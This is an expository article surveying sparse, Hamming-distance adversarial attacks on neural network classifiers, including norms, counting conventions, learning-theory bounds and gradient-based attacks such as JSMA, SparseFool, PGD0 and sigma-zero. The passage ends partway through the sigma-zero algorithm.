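# Adversarial robustness of neural networks to discrete input changes and Hamming-distance attacks

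## Counting changed positions

A neural network that classifies images, programs or sentences can give a wrong answer after someone makes a small change to its input. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and a network is robust to the extent that such changes don't alter its answers. Most research concerns slight changes spread across the whole input, such as making each pixel of a photograph a little lighter or darker. Another kind of attacker replaces a few parts of the input and leaves the rest alone. This attacker might flip bits in a list of a program's features, recolour some pixels, swap words or add an edge to a graph. Researchers usually measure this attacker's power by the number of positions at which the original and altered inputs differ, called the Hamming distance after Richard Hamming, who worked on error-correcting codes.

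Changes to a few pixels also happen without an attacker. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, compare them to failing pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. The altered pixels usually stand out because their colour is unrelated to their surroundings. The network may fail to recognise the object even though a person still can.

### Classifiers and margins

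A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of n numbers, and computes one score per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Write f_j(x) for the score of class j and y for the correct class. The margin is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x)

A positive margin means a correct prediction, and an attack succeeds when it finds an input x′ with a negative margin. The perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x, and its support is the set of positions where δ is nonzero.

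A threat model states which inputs x′ the attacker may use and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the network's gradients, which measure how the margin responds to a very small change in each input value. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs. Some attacks look for any successful change within a budget k, the largest number of positions they may change. Others look for the smallest change that succeeds. Croce and Hein write this second task as the optimisation problem of finding, among all valid inputs that the network puts in a different class, the one closest to x under a chosen distance measure.

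### Four measures of a perturbation

Four measures dominate the literature:

- The l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single entry.
- The l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The l1 norm, ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ|, is the total amount of change.
- The l0 norm, ‖δ‖₀, is the number of entries with δᵢ ≠ 0. It is not a norm in the strict sense, since doubling δ leaves it the same.

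The l0 ball of radius k around an input x is the set of valid inputs that differ from x in at most k positions, where "valid" usually means that every entry is between 0 and 1. An l0 budget of 8 therefore lets up to eight entries take any valid value, while an l-infinity budget of 8/255, a common choice for images, lets every entry change by up to about three percent of its range.

On inputs made of zeros and ones, three of the four measures carry the same information. Each δᵢ is then −1, 0 or 1, so |δᵢ| and δᵢ² both equal 1 where the two inputs differ and 0 elsewhere. Summing over the positions gives

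Hamming distance = ‖δ‖₀ = ‖δ‖₁ = ‖δ‖₂²

Flipping four bits of a binary input produces a change with an l1 norm of 4, an l2 norm of 2 and an l-infinity norm of 1. The l-infinity norm is the same for one flip or a thousand, so an l-infinity budget below 1 rules out every change to the input, and a budget of 1 allows them all.

When entries can take values between 0 and 1, the measures no longer agree. A total change of 1 can turn one black pixel white or be spread invisibly over three thousand entries. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) therefore argues against using the l1 norm as a substitute for the l0 norm, since a limit on the total change does not guarantee that few entries change. The l1 norm is a tempting substitute because the l1 ball, like the l2 and l-infinity balls, is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and standard optimisation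 methods rely on this property. The l0 ball is not convex. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each differ from (0, 0) in one entry, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), differs in two.

### Binary, categorical and continuous inputs

Papers on "l0 robustness" deal with three different kinds of input, and methods do not carry over freely from one to another.

Binary inputs are the simplest case because each position has only one other value, so the attacker only has to choose which positions to change. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) represent an Android app as a vector of binary features. Their attacker looks for the smallest Hamming distance at which the detector classifies a malicious app as harmless. A method designed for continuous data may set a feature to 0.7, which doesn't correspond to any app,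 and rounding that value to 0 or 1 can make the attack fail.

With categorical inputs, each position holds one of several values, such as a word from a vocabulary, and any replacement counts as one change. If each position has K alternatives, an attacker who picks j positions can change them in K^j ways. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) use this count even for grey levels in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, so a step to the neighbouring shade counts the same as a jump from black to white. Many programs store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1. Replacing the category flips two bits, so the Hamming distance over the stored bits is twice the number of replacements. Hamming distance also requires inputs of equal length, so text with inserted or deleted words needs edit distance instead.

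Most work on images assumes that inputs are continuous and that an attacker can change a few of them by any amount. The attacker must then choose both which positions to change and their new values, which come from a continuous range. The l0 norm still counts changed positions, but it no longer equals the l1 norm.

### Pixels or entries

Changes to a colour image can be counted in two ways, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Pixel-wise counting adds one for each pixel in which any value changes, while entry-wise counting adds one for each changed value. Changing a red pixel (1, 0, 0) to white (1, 1, 1) is therefore one change pixel-wise and two entry-wise. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels and 3,072 entries.

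Croce and Hein count changed pixels, as do Zhong and Liu. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that the whole pixel looks different to the eye, however many of its channels change. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, instead treat all 3,072 channel values as independent.

An attacker who can change k pixels is stronger than one who can change k entries. Changing k entries affects at most k pixels, while k pixels contain 3k entries. An image that withstands every change of k pixels therefore withstands every change of k entries, but not necessarily the reverse. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) call the two "not directly comparable" in *Sparse-RS*, and their measurements show how much the choice affects the results. They ran the same random-search attack both ways, with k = 24, on two CIFAR-10 networks,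 one trained on adversarial examples with l2-bounded changes and the other on examples with l1-bounded changes. The figures are robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the attack fails to break.

| Network | 24 pixels | 24 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against l2 changes | 14.3% | 36.6% |
| Trained against l1 changes | 19.0% | 61.7% |

By pixels the two networks are less than five points apart, and by entries the second leads by 25.

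The counting rule can also change how attacks rank. Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero, which minimises the number of changed entries, beat its competitors, including Sparse-PGD, in 17 of 18 settings with a fixed limit on changed entries. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) scores the same attack by changed pixels. With a limit of 20 pixels, σ-zero failed on 19 to 37 percent of test images across nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 6 to 15 percent for one version of Sparse-PGD. The two comparisons also differ in networks and running time, so the counting rule may not explain the whole reversal. It could explain some of it, because minimising the number of changed channels does not push an attack to put its changes into the same few pixels.

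### A linear classifier by hand

Trying every set of positions quickly becomes impractical as the number of changed positions grows. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of five-pixel sets in a 28 × 28 image at about 2.4 trillion. A computer that tested a million sets per second would need four weeks for one image, even with only one new value per pixel.

None of this searching is necessary for a linear classifier. For example, a classifier might have six binary inputs and choose the first of two classes when its score, the weighted sum of the inputs, is positive. The score is then the margin of the first class. With weights (3, −2, 1.5, 1, −0.5, −1) and input (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1), the score is 3 + 1.5 + 1 − 1 = 4.5.

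| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | −2 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of a flip on the score | −3 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Largest fall from a move of up to e | 3e | 2e | 1.5e | e | 0.5e | 0 |

The most harmful flip lowers the score to 1.5, which is still positive. Adding the second most harmful flip lowers it to −0.5 and changes the prediction, so the minimum Hamming distance is 2.

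An l-infinity attacker can instead move every entry by up to e within [0, 1]. Changing the sixth entry doesn't help, because its weight is negative and it is already at 1, so the attacker can't raise it to lower the score. Changing the other five lowers the score by up to 8e, so the prediction holds until 8e reaches 4.5, at e = 0.5625. At that point, the attacker moves five entries more than halfway across their range to do what the other attacker does with two flips. If the inputs are binary, the l-infinity result concerns inputs that cannot occur.

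Sorting works here because each flip has the same effect whatever else the attacker changes. The damage from a set of flips is the sum of their separate damages, so the worst set of k flips is the k most harmful ones. With continuous pixels, the attacker first finds the most harmful value for each pixel, then sorts the pixels in the same way.

### Why sorting fails for a deep network

In a deep network the separate effects are harder to predict, and they need not add up. The gradient can be used to score each pixel, but it describes very small changes, and replacing a pixel is a large change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error of the gradient's prediction for one new pixel by λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ measures how quickly the gradient varies as that pixel changes. In a linear classifier λ is zero, but in trained networks the error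 can be much larger than the prediction. Partway through a search, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks. On five networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it was between −0.21 and 0.04.

An attacker could avoid this error by running the network once for every single change and sorting the true effects. Interactions would remain. Consider four binary inputs, all zero, and the margin

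m(x) = 1 − 0.4x₃ − 0.3x₄ − 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The last term is a ReLU, the most common building block of neural networks, which outputs zero until its input becomes positive. Flipping x₁ or x₂ alone has no effect, so a sorted list puts x₃ and x₄ on top. Flipping those two leaves a margin of 0.3, while flipping x₁ and x₂ together brings it to −1. It is less clear how often real networks behave like this. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the effect of exchanging one changed pixel for another with the sum of the two separate effects, the correlation was 0.95 or higher. The bad predictions therefore seem to matter more than the interactions for a single step of a search, but this does not carry over to choosing twenty pixels at once from the clean image.

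### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from certificates

If an attack changes the prediction with r flips, the minimum distance is at most r. A failed attack doesn't show that the distance is larger, because another technique might still succeed, as Lee and colleagues point out. Robust accuracy under any given attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and sometimes a very loose one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained against Sparse-PGD. With a budget of 20 pixels, the network's robust accuracy was 84.0 and 80.5 percent under the two versions of Sparse-PGD, 61.4 percent under random search, and 58.0 percent under a newer attack. It classified 56.3 percent of images correctly under all four attacks, and adding a fifth could lower this figure but not raise it.

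A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance by proving that no permitted change alters the prediction on a given input. The largest budget for which the proof holds is the certified radius. Some certificates hold with certainty, while others rely on random sampling and hold with a stated confidence. In the six-bit example, the sorted list gives both bounds. Two flips change the prediction, so the distance is at most 2. No single flip removes more than 3 of the 4.5 points, so the certified radius is 1 and the distance is at least 2.

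For deep networks the two bounds seldom meet, because exact verification is NP-complete in general and practical certificates are only approximate. Deng and colleagues describe verifiers that replace the network's margin with a linear function that never exceeds it in the l0 ball. Sorting the pixel contributions and subtracting the k largest gives the lowest value of that function. If this value is positive, the network is robust on that input. If it is negative, the input may still be safe, because the linear function can lie far below the true margin.

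## Why a few changes can be enough

Attacks and certificates bound the number of changes a particular input can withstand, but they don't explain why that number is so often small. One explanation is based on how a network computes its scores. Others are based on how closely packed binary inputs are and how little information training examples provide about nearby inputs.

### Reproducing another input's scores

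Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* that changing about m + 1 inputs should be enough to make a network with m classes predict any chosen class. They consider ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. The input space of such a network divides into regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

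Inside a single region, the attacker only has to solve linear equations. Suppose changing the first two inputs by a and b changes the scores of two classes by 2a + b and a + b. To lower the first score by 3 and raise the second by 3, the attacker needs 2a + b = −3 and a + b = 3, which gives a = −6 and b = 9. With m classes there are m equations, so m changeable inputs are normally enough.

The solution will usually lie outside the region, where the weights are different. Shamir and colleagues therefore proceed in small steps:

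1. Take the original input x and any input y from the target class. Compute the scores along the straight line from x to y. They trace a path made of finitely many straight pieces.
2. Choose m inputs of x to change and freeze the rest.
3. Solve the equations for the direction in which those m inputs must move so that the scores follow the path.
4. Move until a ReLU switches on or off or the path bends, then recompute the weights and repeat.

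If the attacker reaches the end of the path, the altered x has exactly the same scores as y, although the two may look nothing alike. The altered x is still within Hamming distance m of the original x, because the attacker moves the same inputs at every step. The l0 norm doesn't depend on how far or how often those inputs move, whereas under the l2 norm the moves would add up.

The attack can get stuck just past a ReLU boundary, where the new equations may point back towards the old region. Changing one extra input solves this, because m equations in m + 1 unknowns have a line of solutions, part of which lies beyond the boundary. The steps can also keep getting shorter and stall before the end of the path. Because Shamir and colleagues could not prove that this never happens, they pick among the solutions at random and try again, and the m + 1 figure rests partly on experiment.

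The experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each (28 × 28), and a small network with 95.72 percent accuracy. Shamir and colleagues picked the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images and ran the randomised method 1,000 times. Many runs stalled, but by changing only those 11 pixels they made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits. When the target was a 3, the network's ten scores for the altered image matched its scores for the target to two decimal places. They found no solution with 10 pixels, but this is weak evidence about the minimum distance. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer doesn't need to match all ten scores and may need to change far fewer pixels.

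Having many inputs to choose from can also reduce the number of changes needed. In a simpler model, Shamir and colleagues replace the network with 20 linear tests with random weights, whose yes-or-no results divide the input space into about a million cells, one for each pattern of results. Large enough changes to two inputs can produce 40 of these patterns, depending on the ratio between the changes. With 250 inputs there are 31,125 pairs, enough in principle to cover every pattern. In simulations the pairs covered about 35 percent, because different pairs can produce the same pattern, and the share rose quickly towards 100 percent as the number of inputs grew.

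This argument assumes that an input can take any value, however large. The six-bit linear classifier in the previous section needed two flips, but if its first input could be set to −1, that change alone would lower the score from 4.5 to −1.5. Pixels have a limited range, which rules out changes such as −6 and 9. Shamir and colleagues leave open how many more pixels an attacker needs when values are bounded. The argument fails altogether for binary inputs, because there is no continuous path to follow. Eleven bits have only 2,048 settings, and perhaps none of them gives the desired scores.

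Shamir and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, should not eliminate these examples. This looks doubtful when pixel values are bounded. The CIFAR-10 network trained against Sparse-PGD also has ten classes, yet it withstood all four 20-pixel attacks on more than half of the images. The attacks may have missed some solutions, but if changing 11 colour values were enough to fool the network on almost any image, they would probably have succeeded more often.

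### Two definitions of robust risk

The other two explanations need a more careful definition of error. Write h for the classifier and c for the true rule, which gives the correct label of every possible input, including altered ones. Draw an input x at random and let the attacker replace it with any x′ that differs in at most k positions. Researchers use two main definitions of the robust risk:

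- The error-region risk is the probability that some permitted x′ has h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier must be right about the altered input.
- The constant-in-the-ball risk is the probability that some permitted x′ has h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier must keep giving the original input's correct label.

The robust accuracies in the previous section use the second definition. A close variant requires only that the prediction change, h(x′) ≠ h(x), which is equivalent when the original prediction is correct. The error-region and constant-in-the-ball risks are equal if no permitted change alters the true label, but on binary inputs some permitted change often does.

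A monotone conjunction is a rule that answers "yes" when every bit in a chosen set is 1. If the set has three bits and all inputs are equally likely, one flip can change the true answer for half of the inputs, made up of the 1/8 with three ones and the 3/8 with exactly one zero. A classifier identical to the true rule therefore has an error-region risk of zero but a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1/2. A classifier that always answers "no" has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1/8. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proves that with a budget of one flip, always answering "no" has a lower constant-in-the-ball risk than the true rule for every monotone conjunction.

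A classifier can also look more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) trained a standard algorithm on 7,232 random inputs of 100 bits. The algorithm starts with the conjunction of all 100 bits and drops a bit whenever a "yes" example contradicts it. When the true conjunction has 20 or more bits, "yes" examples are so rare that the training set almost never contains one, and the algorithm keeps its starting conjunction. Changing this classifier's prediction takes about 50 bit flips on average. But if the true conjunction has 20 bits, about 10 flips make the correct answer "yes" while the classifier still predicts "no".

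### How errors spread on the hypercube

Diochnos and colleagues then use the error-region definition to prove a limit that holds for every classifier. Their inputs are drawn uniformly from the Boolean hypercube {0, 1}ⁿ, the set of all n-bit strings. The strings that the classifier gets wrong form its error region, so if this region contains 1 percent of all strings, the ordinary error is 1 percent. An attacker who can flip up to k bits succeeds from any string in the region or within k flips of it, and the robust risk is the fraction of all strings from which the attacker succeeds.

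The isoperimetric inequality gives the slowest rate at which a region can grow. On a flat surface, a disc has the shortest boundary for its area. On the hypercube, the corresponding shape is the l0 ball. Any other set of the same size grows at least as fast, so the growth of a ball determines how many flips are always enough. A ball centred on the all-zeros string consists of the strings with at most a certain number of ones.

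For n = 784, a random string has 392 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √784 / 2 = 14. About 1 percent of all strings have at most 359 ones, and slightly more than half have at most 392. The difference is 33 ones, so that many flips raise the risk from 1 percent to one half. In general, the lowest 1 percent of a bell curve ends 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Each standard deviation is √n / 2, which gives the limit of about 1.17√n flips for large n. Raising the risk to 99 percent takes twice as many flips, or about 66 here.

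Diochnos and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker limit for every n. If the ordinary error is μ, then

√(n · ln(1/μ) / 2)

flips are enough to raise the risk to one half. With an error of 1 percent, this comes to 1.52√n, or about 43 flips for 784 bits. Greater accuracy helps surprisingly little: with an error of one in a million, the limit is still only 74. If the classifier makes no errors at all, the theorem says nothing, since there is no wrong answer to reach.

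Many classifiers would be less robust than one whose errors form a Hamming ball. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly when seven particular bits are all 1, which happens for 1 in 128 inputs. Half of all inputs have at least four ones among those bits, so changing at most three bits is enough to make the classifier wrong on half of all inputs. The theorem doesn't show how to find the flips, though, and an attacker may not know where the classifier is wrong.

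### Random bits and real data

A random string of 784 bits, displayed as an image, looks like television static. Handwritten digits take up a tiny part of the hypercube, and Diochnos and colleagues state that their bounds don't cover images or other practical data.

The effect of a few flips can depend heavily on how the data is distributed. Suppose each input stores 67 copies of each of 11 random bits and fills the remaining 47 positions with zeros. The true rule and the classifier both first take a majority vote among the copies of each bit. Changing one majority takes at least 34 flips, so a classifier with an error of 1 percent still has a risk of 1 percent after 33 flips. On uniform data, 33 flips raise the risk to one half.

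Robust classification seems to require data confined to a small part of the input space. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that, for l2 changes, a robust classifier can exist only if the data is concentrated. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) derives limits on robustness that depend on the data distribution. It also gives an example of a class of images for which it finds no fundamental link between robustness and the number of dimensions.

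Shamir and colleagues make a related objection to arguments based on volume. The natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of the inputs that a network assigns to that class, and they may lie far from the decision boundary even if most of those inputs are close to it. The √n result is therefore mainly a concern for widely spread data, and it doesn't estimate how many pixels must change to fool a digit classifier.

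### What training examples leave open

Even if a robust classifier exists, a learning algorithm may be unable to find it. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that is given a class of rules containing the true one, along with randomly drawn, correctly labelled examples. The learner must find a classifier with low error-region risk. Learning counts as efficient if the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with n and the required accuracy and confidence.

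Without assumptions about the data, a single bit flip can defeat the learner. Suppose the true rule copies either the first bit or the second, and these two bits are equal in every example. Every example then fits both rules, so without an attacker, a learner can pick either one and have perfect accuracy. But once an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and any classifier is wrong under one of them. Its risks under the two rules add up to at least 1, so at least one of these risks is 1/2 or more, no matter how many examples the learner sees.

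Gourdeau and colleagues generalize this. They prove that if the data can have any distribution, no class of rules is efficiently learnable against an attacker who can flip one bit, except trivial classes that contain only one rule, or two rules that disagree on every input.

The example with duplicate bits is rather artificial, and an input whose two copies disagree may be meaningless. Gourdeau remarks that it may be unfair to expect correct answers on such inputs. The positive results therefore assume that flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor. This assumption holds for the uniform distribution and allows some dependence between features, but it excludes exact duplicates.

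Under this assumption, monotone conjunctions are efficiently learnable against an attacker who can flip on the order of log n bits. If that number grows any faster, efficient learning is impossible even under the uniform distribution. To see why, suppose the attacker can flip 10 bits and there are two possible rules, each a conjunction of 20 bits, with no bits in common. A random input satisfies a given conjunction with a probability of about one in a million, so even among 360,000 examples there is at least an even chance that none satisfies either. In that case, the learner sees only "no" labels and can't tell which conjunction is the true rule. But more than half of all inputs already have at least ten ones among the 20 bits of a given conjunction, so the attacker can satisfy it with ten flips or fewer. The two rules usually disagree on the resulting input.

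This difficulty disappears when the attacker can change at most on the order of log n bits. If the conjunction is short, enough examples satisfy it that the learner can identify its bits. If it is long, the attacker rarely succeeds because few inputs are close enough to satisfying it.

In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) derive a lower bound from the example. For any constant κ below 2 and large enough n, robustly learning monotone conjunctions against k flips takes at least 2^(κk) training examples. The bound also applies to any class that contains them, including linear classifiers. Without an attacker, the number of training examples needed for conjunctions grows only in proportion to n. For 784 bits and the 33 flips from the hypercube calculation, the same reasoning shows that even 10¹⁹ training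 examples would not be enough for a reliable guarantee.

An earlier bound grew like 2^(ck²/n) for a constant c, so it was weak until k reached about √n. The newer bound applies to much weaker attackers, but it concerns the hardest rules in a class and does not predict the robust accuracy measured by attacks on images.

Gourdeau and colleagues also prove a positive result for decision lists, which apply a series of if-then tests and stop at the first one that fits. If each test involves at most a fixed number of bits, efficient learning is possible even against an attacker with log n flips. Their bound on the number of examples is polynomial in n, but its degree is very large, on the order of 32,768 for tests on two bits and uniform data. They don't claim that so many examples are necessary. They left open whether every efficient ordinary learner can withstand log n flips under the uniform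 distribution.

Extra information helps the learner only if it is of the right kind. Gourdeau lets the learner ask for the true labels of inputs near the training examples, but the exponential dependence on the attacker's budget remains for conjunctions. With a more powerful kind of question, the learner can ask whether the classifier agrees with the true rule everywhere within a given distance of an example, and get a counterexample if it doesn't. Without assumptions about the data, this makes robust learning possible for many classes if the distance equals the attacker's budget, but robust learning remains impossible for a wide range of classes if the distance is any smaller.

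### Results that depend on the definition

The one-bit impossibility theorem holds for the error-region risk. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove almost the opposite under the constant-in-the-ball definition in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. They show that, for any set of permitted changes and any class of rules with finite VC dimension, a learner with a large enough finite sample can get arbitrarily close to the lowest robust risk of any rule in the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The learner may have to use a classifier from outside the class, and the number of examples it needs can be exponential in the VC dimension.

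The difference comes from whether the learner has the labels of altered inputs. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, every altered version of a training example keeps the original's label, so the learner can add all these versions to the training data. Under the error-region definition, an altered version may have a different label, which the learner doesn't have.

The guarantee in the theorem of Montasser and colleagues can still be useless, because it only compares the learner with the best rule in the class. Suppose every rule in the class copies one bit of the input. Flipping that bit always changes the answer, so every rule has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, and a learner that matches the best of them can also have a risk of 1.

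The lower bound for conjunctions also depends on the definition. In the 20-bit example, a classifier that always answers "no" has a constant-in-the-ball risk of about one in a million, whatever the budget. A learner that sees only "no" labels will easily find this classifier.

The hypercube argument works under both definitions, but it starts from a different set in each. For the constant-in-the-ball risk, one can apply the isoperimetric inequality to all inputs whose true label is "yes". If these make up 1 percent of 784-bit strings, at least 49 percent of all strings are "no" inputs within 33 flips of a "yes". Those flips change even a perfect classifier's answer, because they change the correct answer too. Whether this should count as a failure depends on the application.

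Gourdeau and colleagues (2019) also show that computing time can be an obstacle under either definition. They start with a problem that no efficient algorithm can learn, repeat each input bit many times, and add the correct label as a final bit. An ordinary learner can get perfect accuracy by copying the final bit, but an attacker can flip it, so a robust learner has to solve the original problem. Because the input bits are repeated, the attacker can't change the true answer, so the two definitions agree. A modest number of examples contains enough information to find a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm can find one.

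## Attacks that follow the gradient

Most of the arguments in the previous section show that a few harmful changes exist but don't give a practical way to find them. A white-box attacker can search for them using the gradient, which takes only one backward pass to compute. Attacks with l2 or l-infinity budgets usually use projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. If the result lies outside the permitted set, the attacker replaces it with the nearest permitted input, then takes the next step.

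Both parts of this method work poorly when the attacker measures a perturbation by the number of positions it changes. This count, the l0 norm, gives no direction to follow, because reducing a change from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves it the same. The count drops only when a change reaches exactly zero, where it has no derivative. Finding the nearest permitted input is easy, but this can undo most of a step because the l0 ball is not convex. If a step changes a thousand pixels slightly and the budget is 20, 980 pixels return to their original values, and the remaining 20 may barely affect the margin. Finding the smallest successful set of changes is NP-hard in general, so practical attacks only approximate it.

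Minimum-norm attacks look for the fewest changes that fool the network, while fixed-budget attacks work within a given budget of k changes. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives an upper bound on the fewest changes needed for each image, and these bounds give the robust accuracy at every budget. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each k, but it can use all k changes from the first step and wastes no effort on getting from 15 changes to 12 when the budget is 20.

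### Four early attacks

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) describe the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which greedily selects inputs to change to make the network predict a chosen target class. For each input value, it computes how a small increase would affect the target's score and the sum of all other scores. An input's saliency is zero if the increase would lower the target's score or raise the sum of the others. Otherwise, its saliency is the product of the sizes of the two effects, so an input that raises the target's score by 0.5 per unit and lowers the sum of the others by 0.4 has a saliency of 0.2. The attack changes the input with the highest saliency by a preset amount, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the network predicts the target or the number of changes reaches a limit.

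The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that JSMA succeeded 97 percent of the time while changing 4.02 percent of the input features, which is about 32 pixels of an MNIST digit. It also describes the attack as very slow. One version scores pairs of pixels, and a 224 × 224 image has more than a billion pairs.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, work in the opposite direction. They first run an l2 attack that can change every pixel. They then freeze, at their original values, the pixels that matter least and run the attack again on the rest. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), they repeat this until so many pixels are frozen that the l2 attack fails. The remaining set is minimal in the sense that the procedure couldn't shrink it further, but a smaller set may exist. A pixel frozen early can't be changed later, even if changing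 it would have been useful in combination with the remaining pixels.

A third approach replaces the l0 norm with the l1 norm, which often leads to sparse solutions. For example, the six-bit linear classifier from the first section has a score of 4.5 and a largest weight of 3, so the smallest total change that brings the score to zero lowers only the first input, by 1.5. This would move that input from 1 to −0.5, which is not a valid bit value. Clipping it to 0 leaves a score of 1.5 and the same prediction.

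In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) found that this happens in deep networks too. They adapted DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly replaces the network with a linear approximation, to the l1 norm. The adapted attack fooled an ImageNet network on almost every image by changing 0.037 percent of the pixels on average, but its success rate fell to 13 percent when they clipped the pixels to valid values. Clipping matters much less for l2 and l-infinity attacks, because their changes are small and rarely push a pixel outside the valid range.

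SparseFool therefore keeps values within their limits from the start. It uses the ordinary l2 version of DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary and treats the boundary there as flat. It then moves the input value with the largest weight until the input reaches this flat boundary or the value reaches its limit. If the value reaches its limit first, SparseFool leaves it there and moves the value with the next largest weight. On the six-bit classifier, it would lower the first input to 0 and raise the second to 0.75. Real boundaries are flat only locally, so the network may still give the original answer after these changes. If it does, SparseFool computes a new boundary point and starts again from the altered image.

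SparseFool needed 2.9 times fewer changes than JSMA on MNIST and 2.4 times fewer on CIFAR-10, where it was also 15.5 times faster. However, it ranks positions by weight alone and ignores how far each value can still move. It would change a value of 0.1 with a weight of 3, which can lower the score by only 0.3, before a value of 1 with a weight of 2, which can lower it by 2. The attack also works poorly on robust networks. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, it changed a median of at least 3,070 of the 3,072 entries on three of four robust CIFAR-10 networks.

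PGD₀, by Croce and Hein, is the most direct adaptation of PGD to a fixed budget. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the whole image and then keeps only k changed pixels. To find the nearest permitted image exactly, it first clips every pixel to its valid range and then computes a gain for each pixel:

gain = (proposed − original)² − (proposed − clipped)²

For colour images, it sums this gain over the three channels. The k pixels with the largest gains keep their clipped values, and the rest return to their original values. Suppose a step moves one grey pixel from 0.9 to 1.5 and another from 0.5 to 0.9. The first pixel has the larger proposed change, but its gain is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the second.

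Zhong and Liu observe that PGD₀ easily gets stuck. One likely reason is that every pixel outside the chosen set starts each step from its original value. To enter the set, such a pixel has to gain more in a single step than a chosen pixel has accumulated over many steps.

### σ-zero

Cinà and colleagues avoid a hard limit during the search and look for the minimum number of changed entries. Their attack, σ-zero, replaces the count with a smooth function that has a gradient:

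Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

An unchanged entry contributes 0, and an entry whose square is much larger than σ contributes almost 1. As σ shrinks towards zero, the sum approaches the l0 norm. The table gives the sum for the perturbation (0.8, 0.05, 0), whose l0 norm is 2. The slope is the sum's derivative with respect to each entry and shows how strongly gradient descent pulls that entry towards zero.

| Entry | Value, σ = 0.1 | Value, σ = 0.001 | Slope, σ = 0.1 | Slope, σ = 0.001 |
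|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.865 | 0.998 | 0.29 | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.714 | 0.95 | 8.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.889 | 1.713 | | |

With the smaller σ, the attack's default, the sum is much closer to 2. The slopes also suit the task better, because they push the small change strongly towards zero but barely push the large one, which probably contributes most to the attack. The l1 norm would push both equally.

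The full objective is this smooth count, divided by the number of entries so that it stays between 0 and 1, plus a classification loss:

max(margin, 0) + 1 if the prediction is still correct

While the prediction is correct, the gradient of the margin moves the search towards an adversarial example. Once the network is wrong, the loss is zero and only the smooth count is left, so the attack starts to reduce the number of changes. If this makes the prediction correct again, the margin returns to the objective. The extra 1 has zero gradient, so it doesn't affect the direction of a step, but it ensures that every successful perturbation has a lower objective than every unsuccessful one. Because the loss switches on and off with the prediction, the attacker doesn't have to choose a weight for the two goals, unlike in Carlini and Wagner's formulation.

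The attack starts with δ = 0, a step size η = 1 and a threshold τ = 0.3. By default, each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to δ.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, so that this entry becomes 1 or −1.
3. Subtract η times the result from δ, and clip the altered image to values between 0 and 1.
4. Set every entry of δ below τ in absolute value to zero.
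5. Reduce η slightly, following a cosine curve.
6. Raise τ by 0.01η if the network is now wrong, or lower it by the same amount if it is right.
7. Save δ if the network is wrong and δ has fewer nonzero entries than any earlier success.

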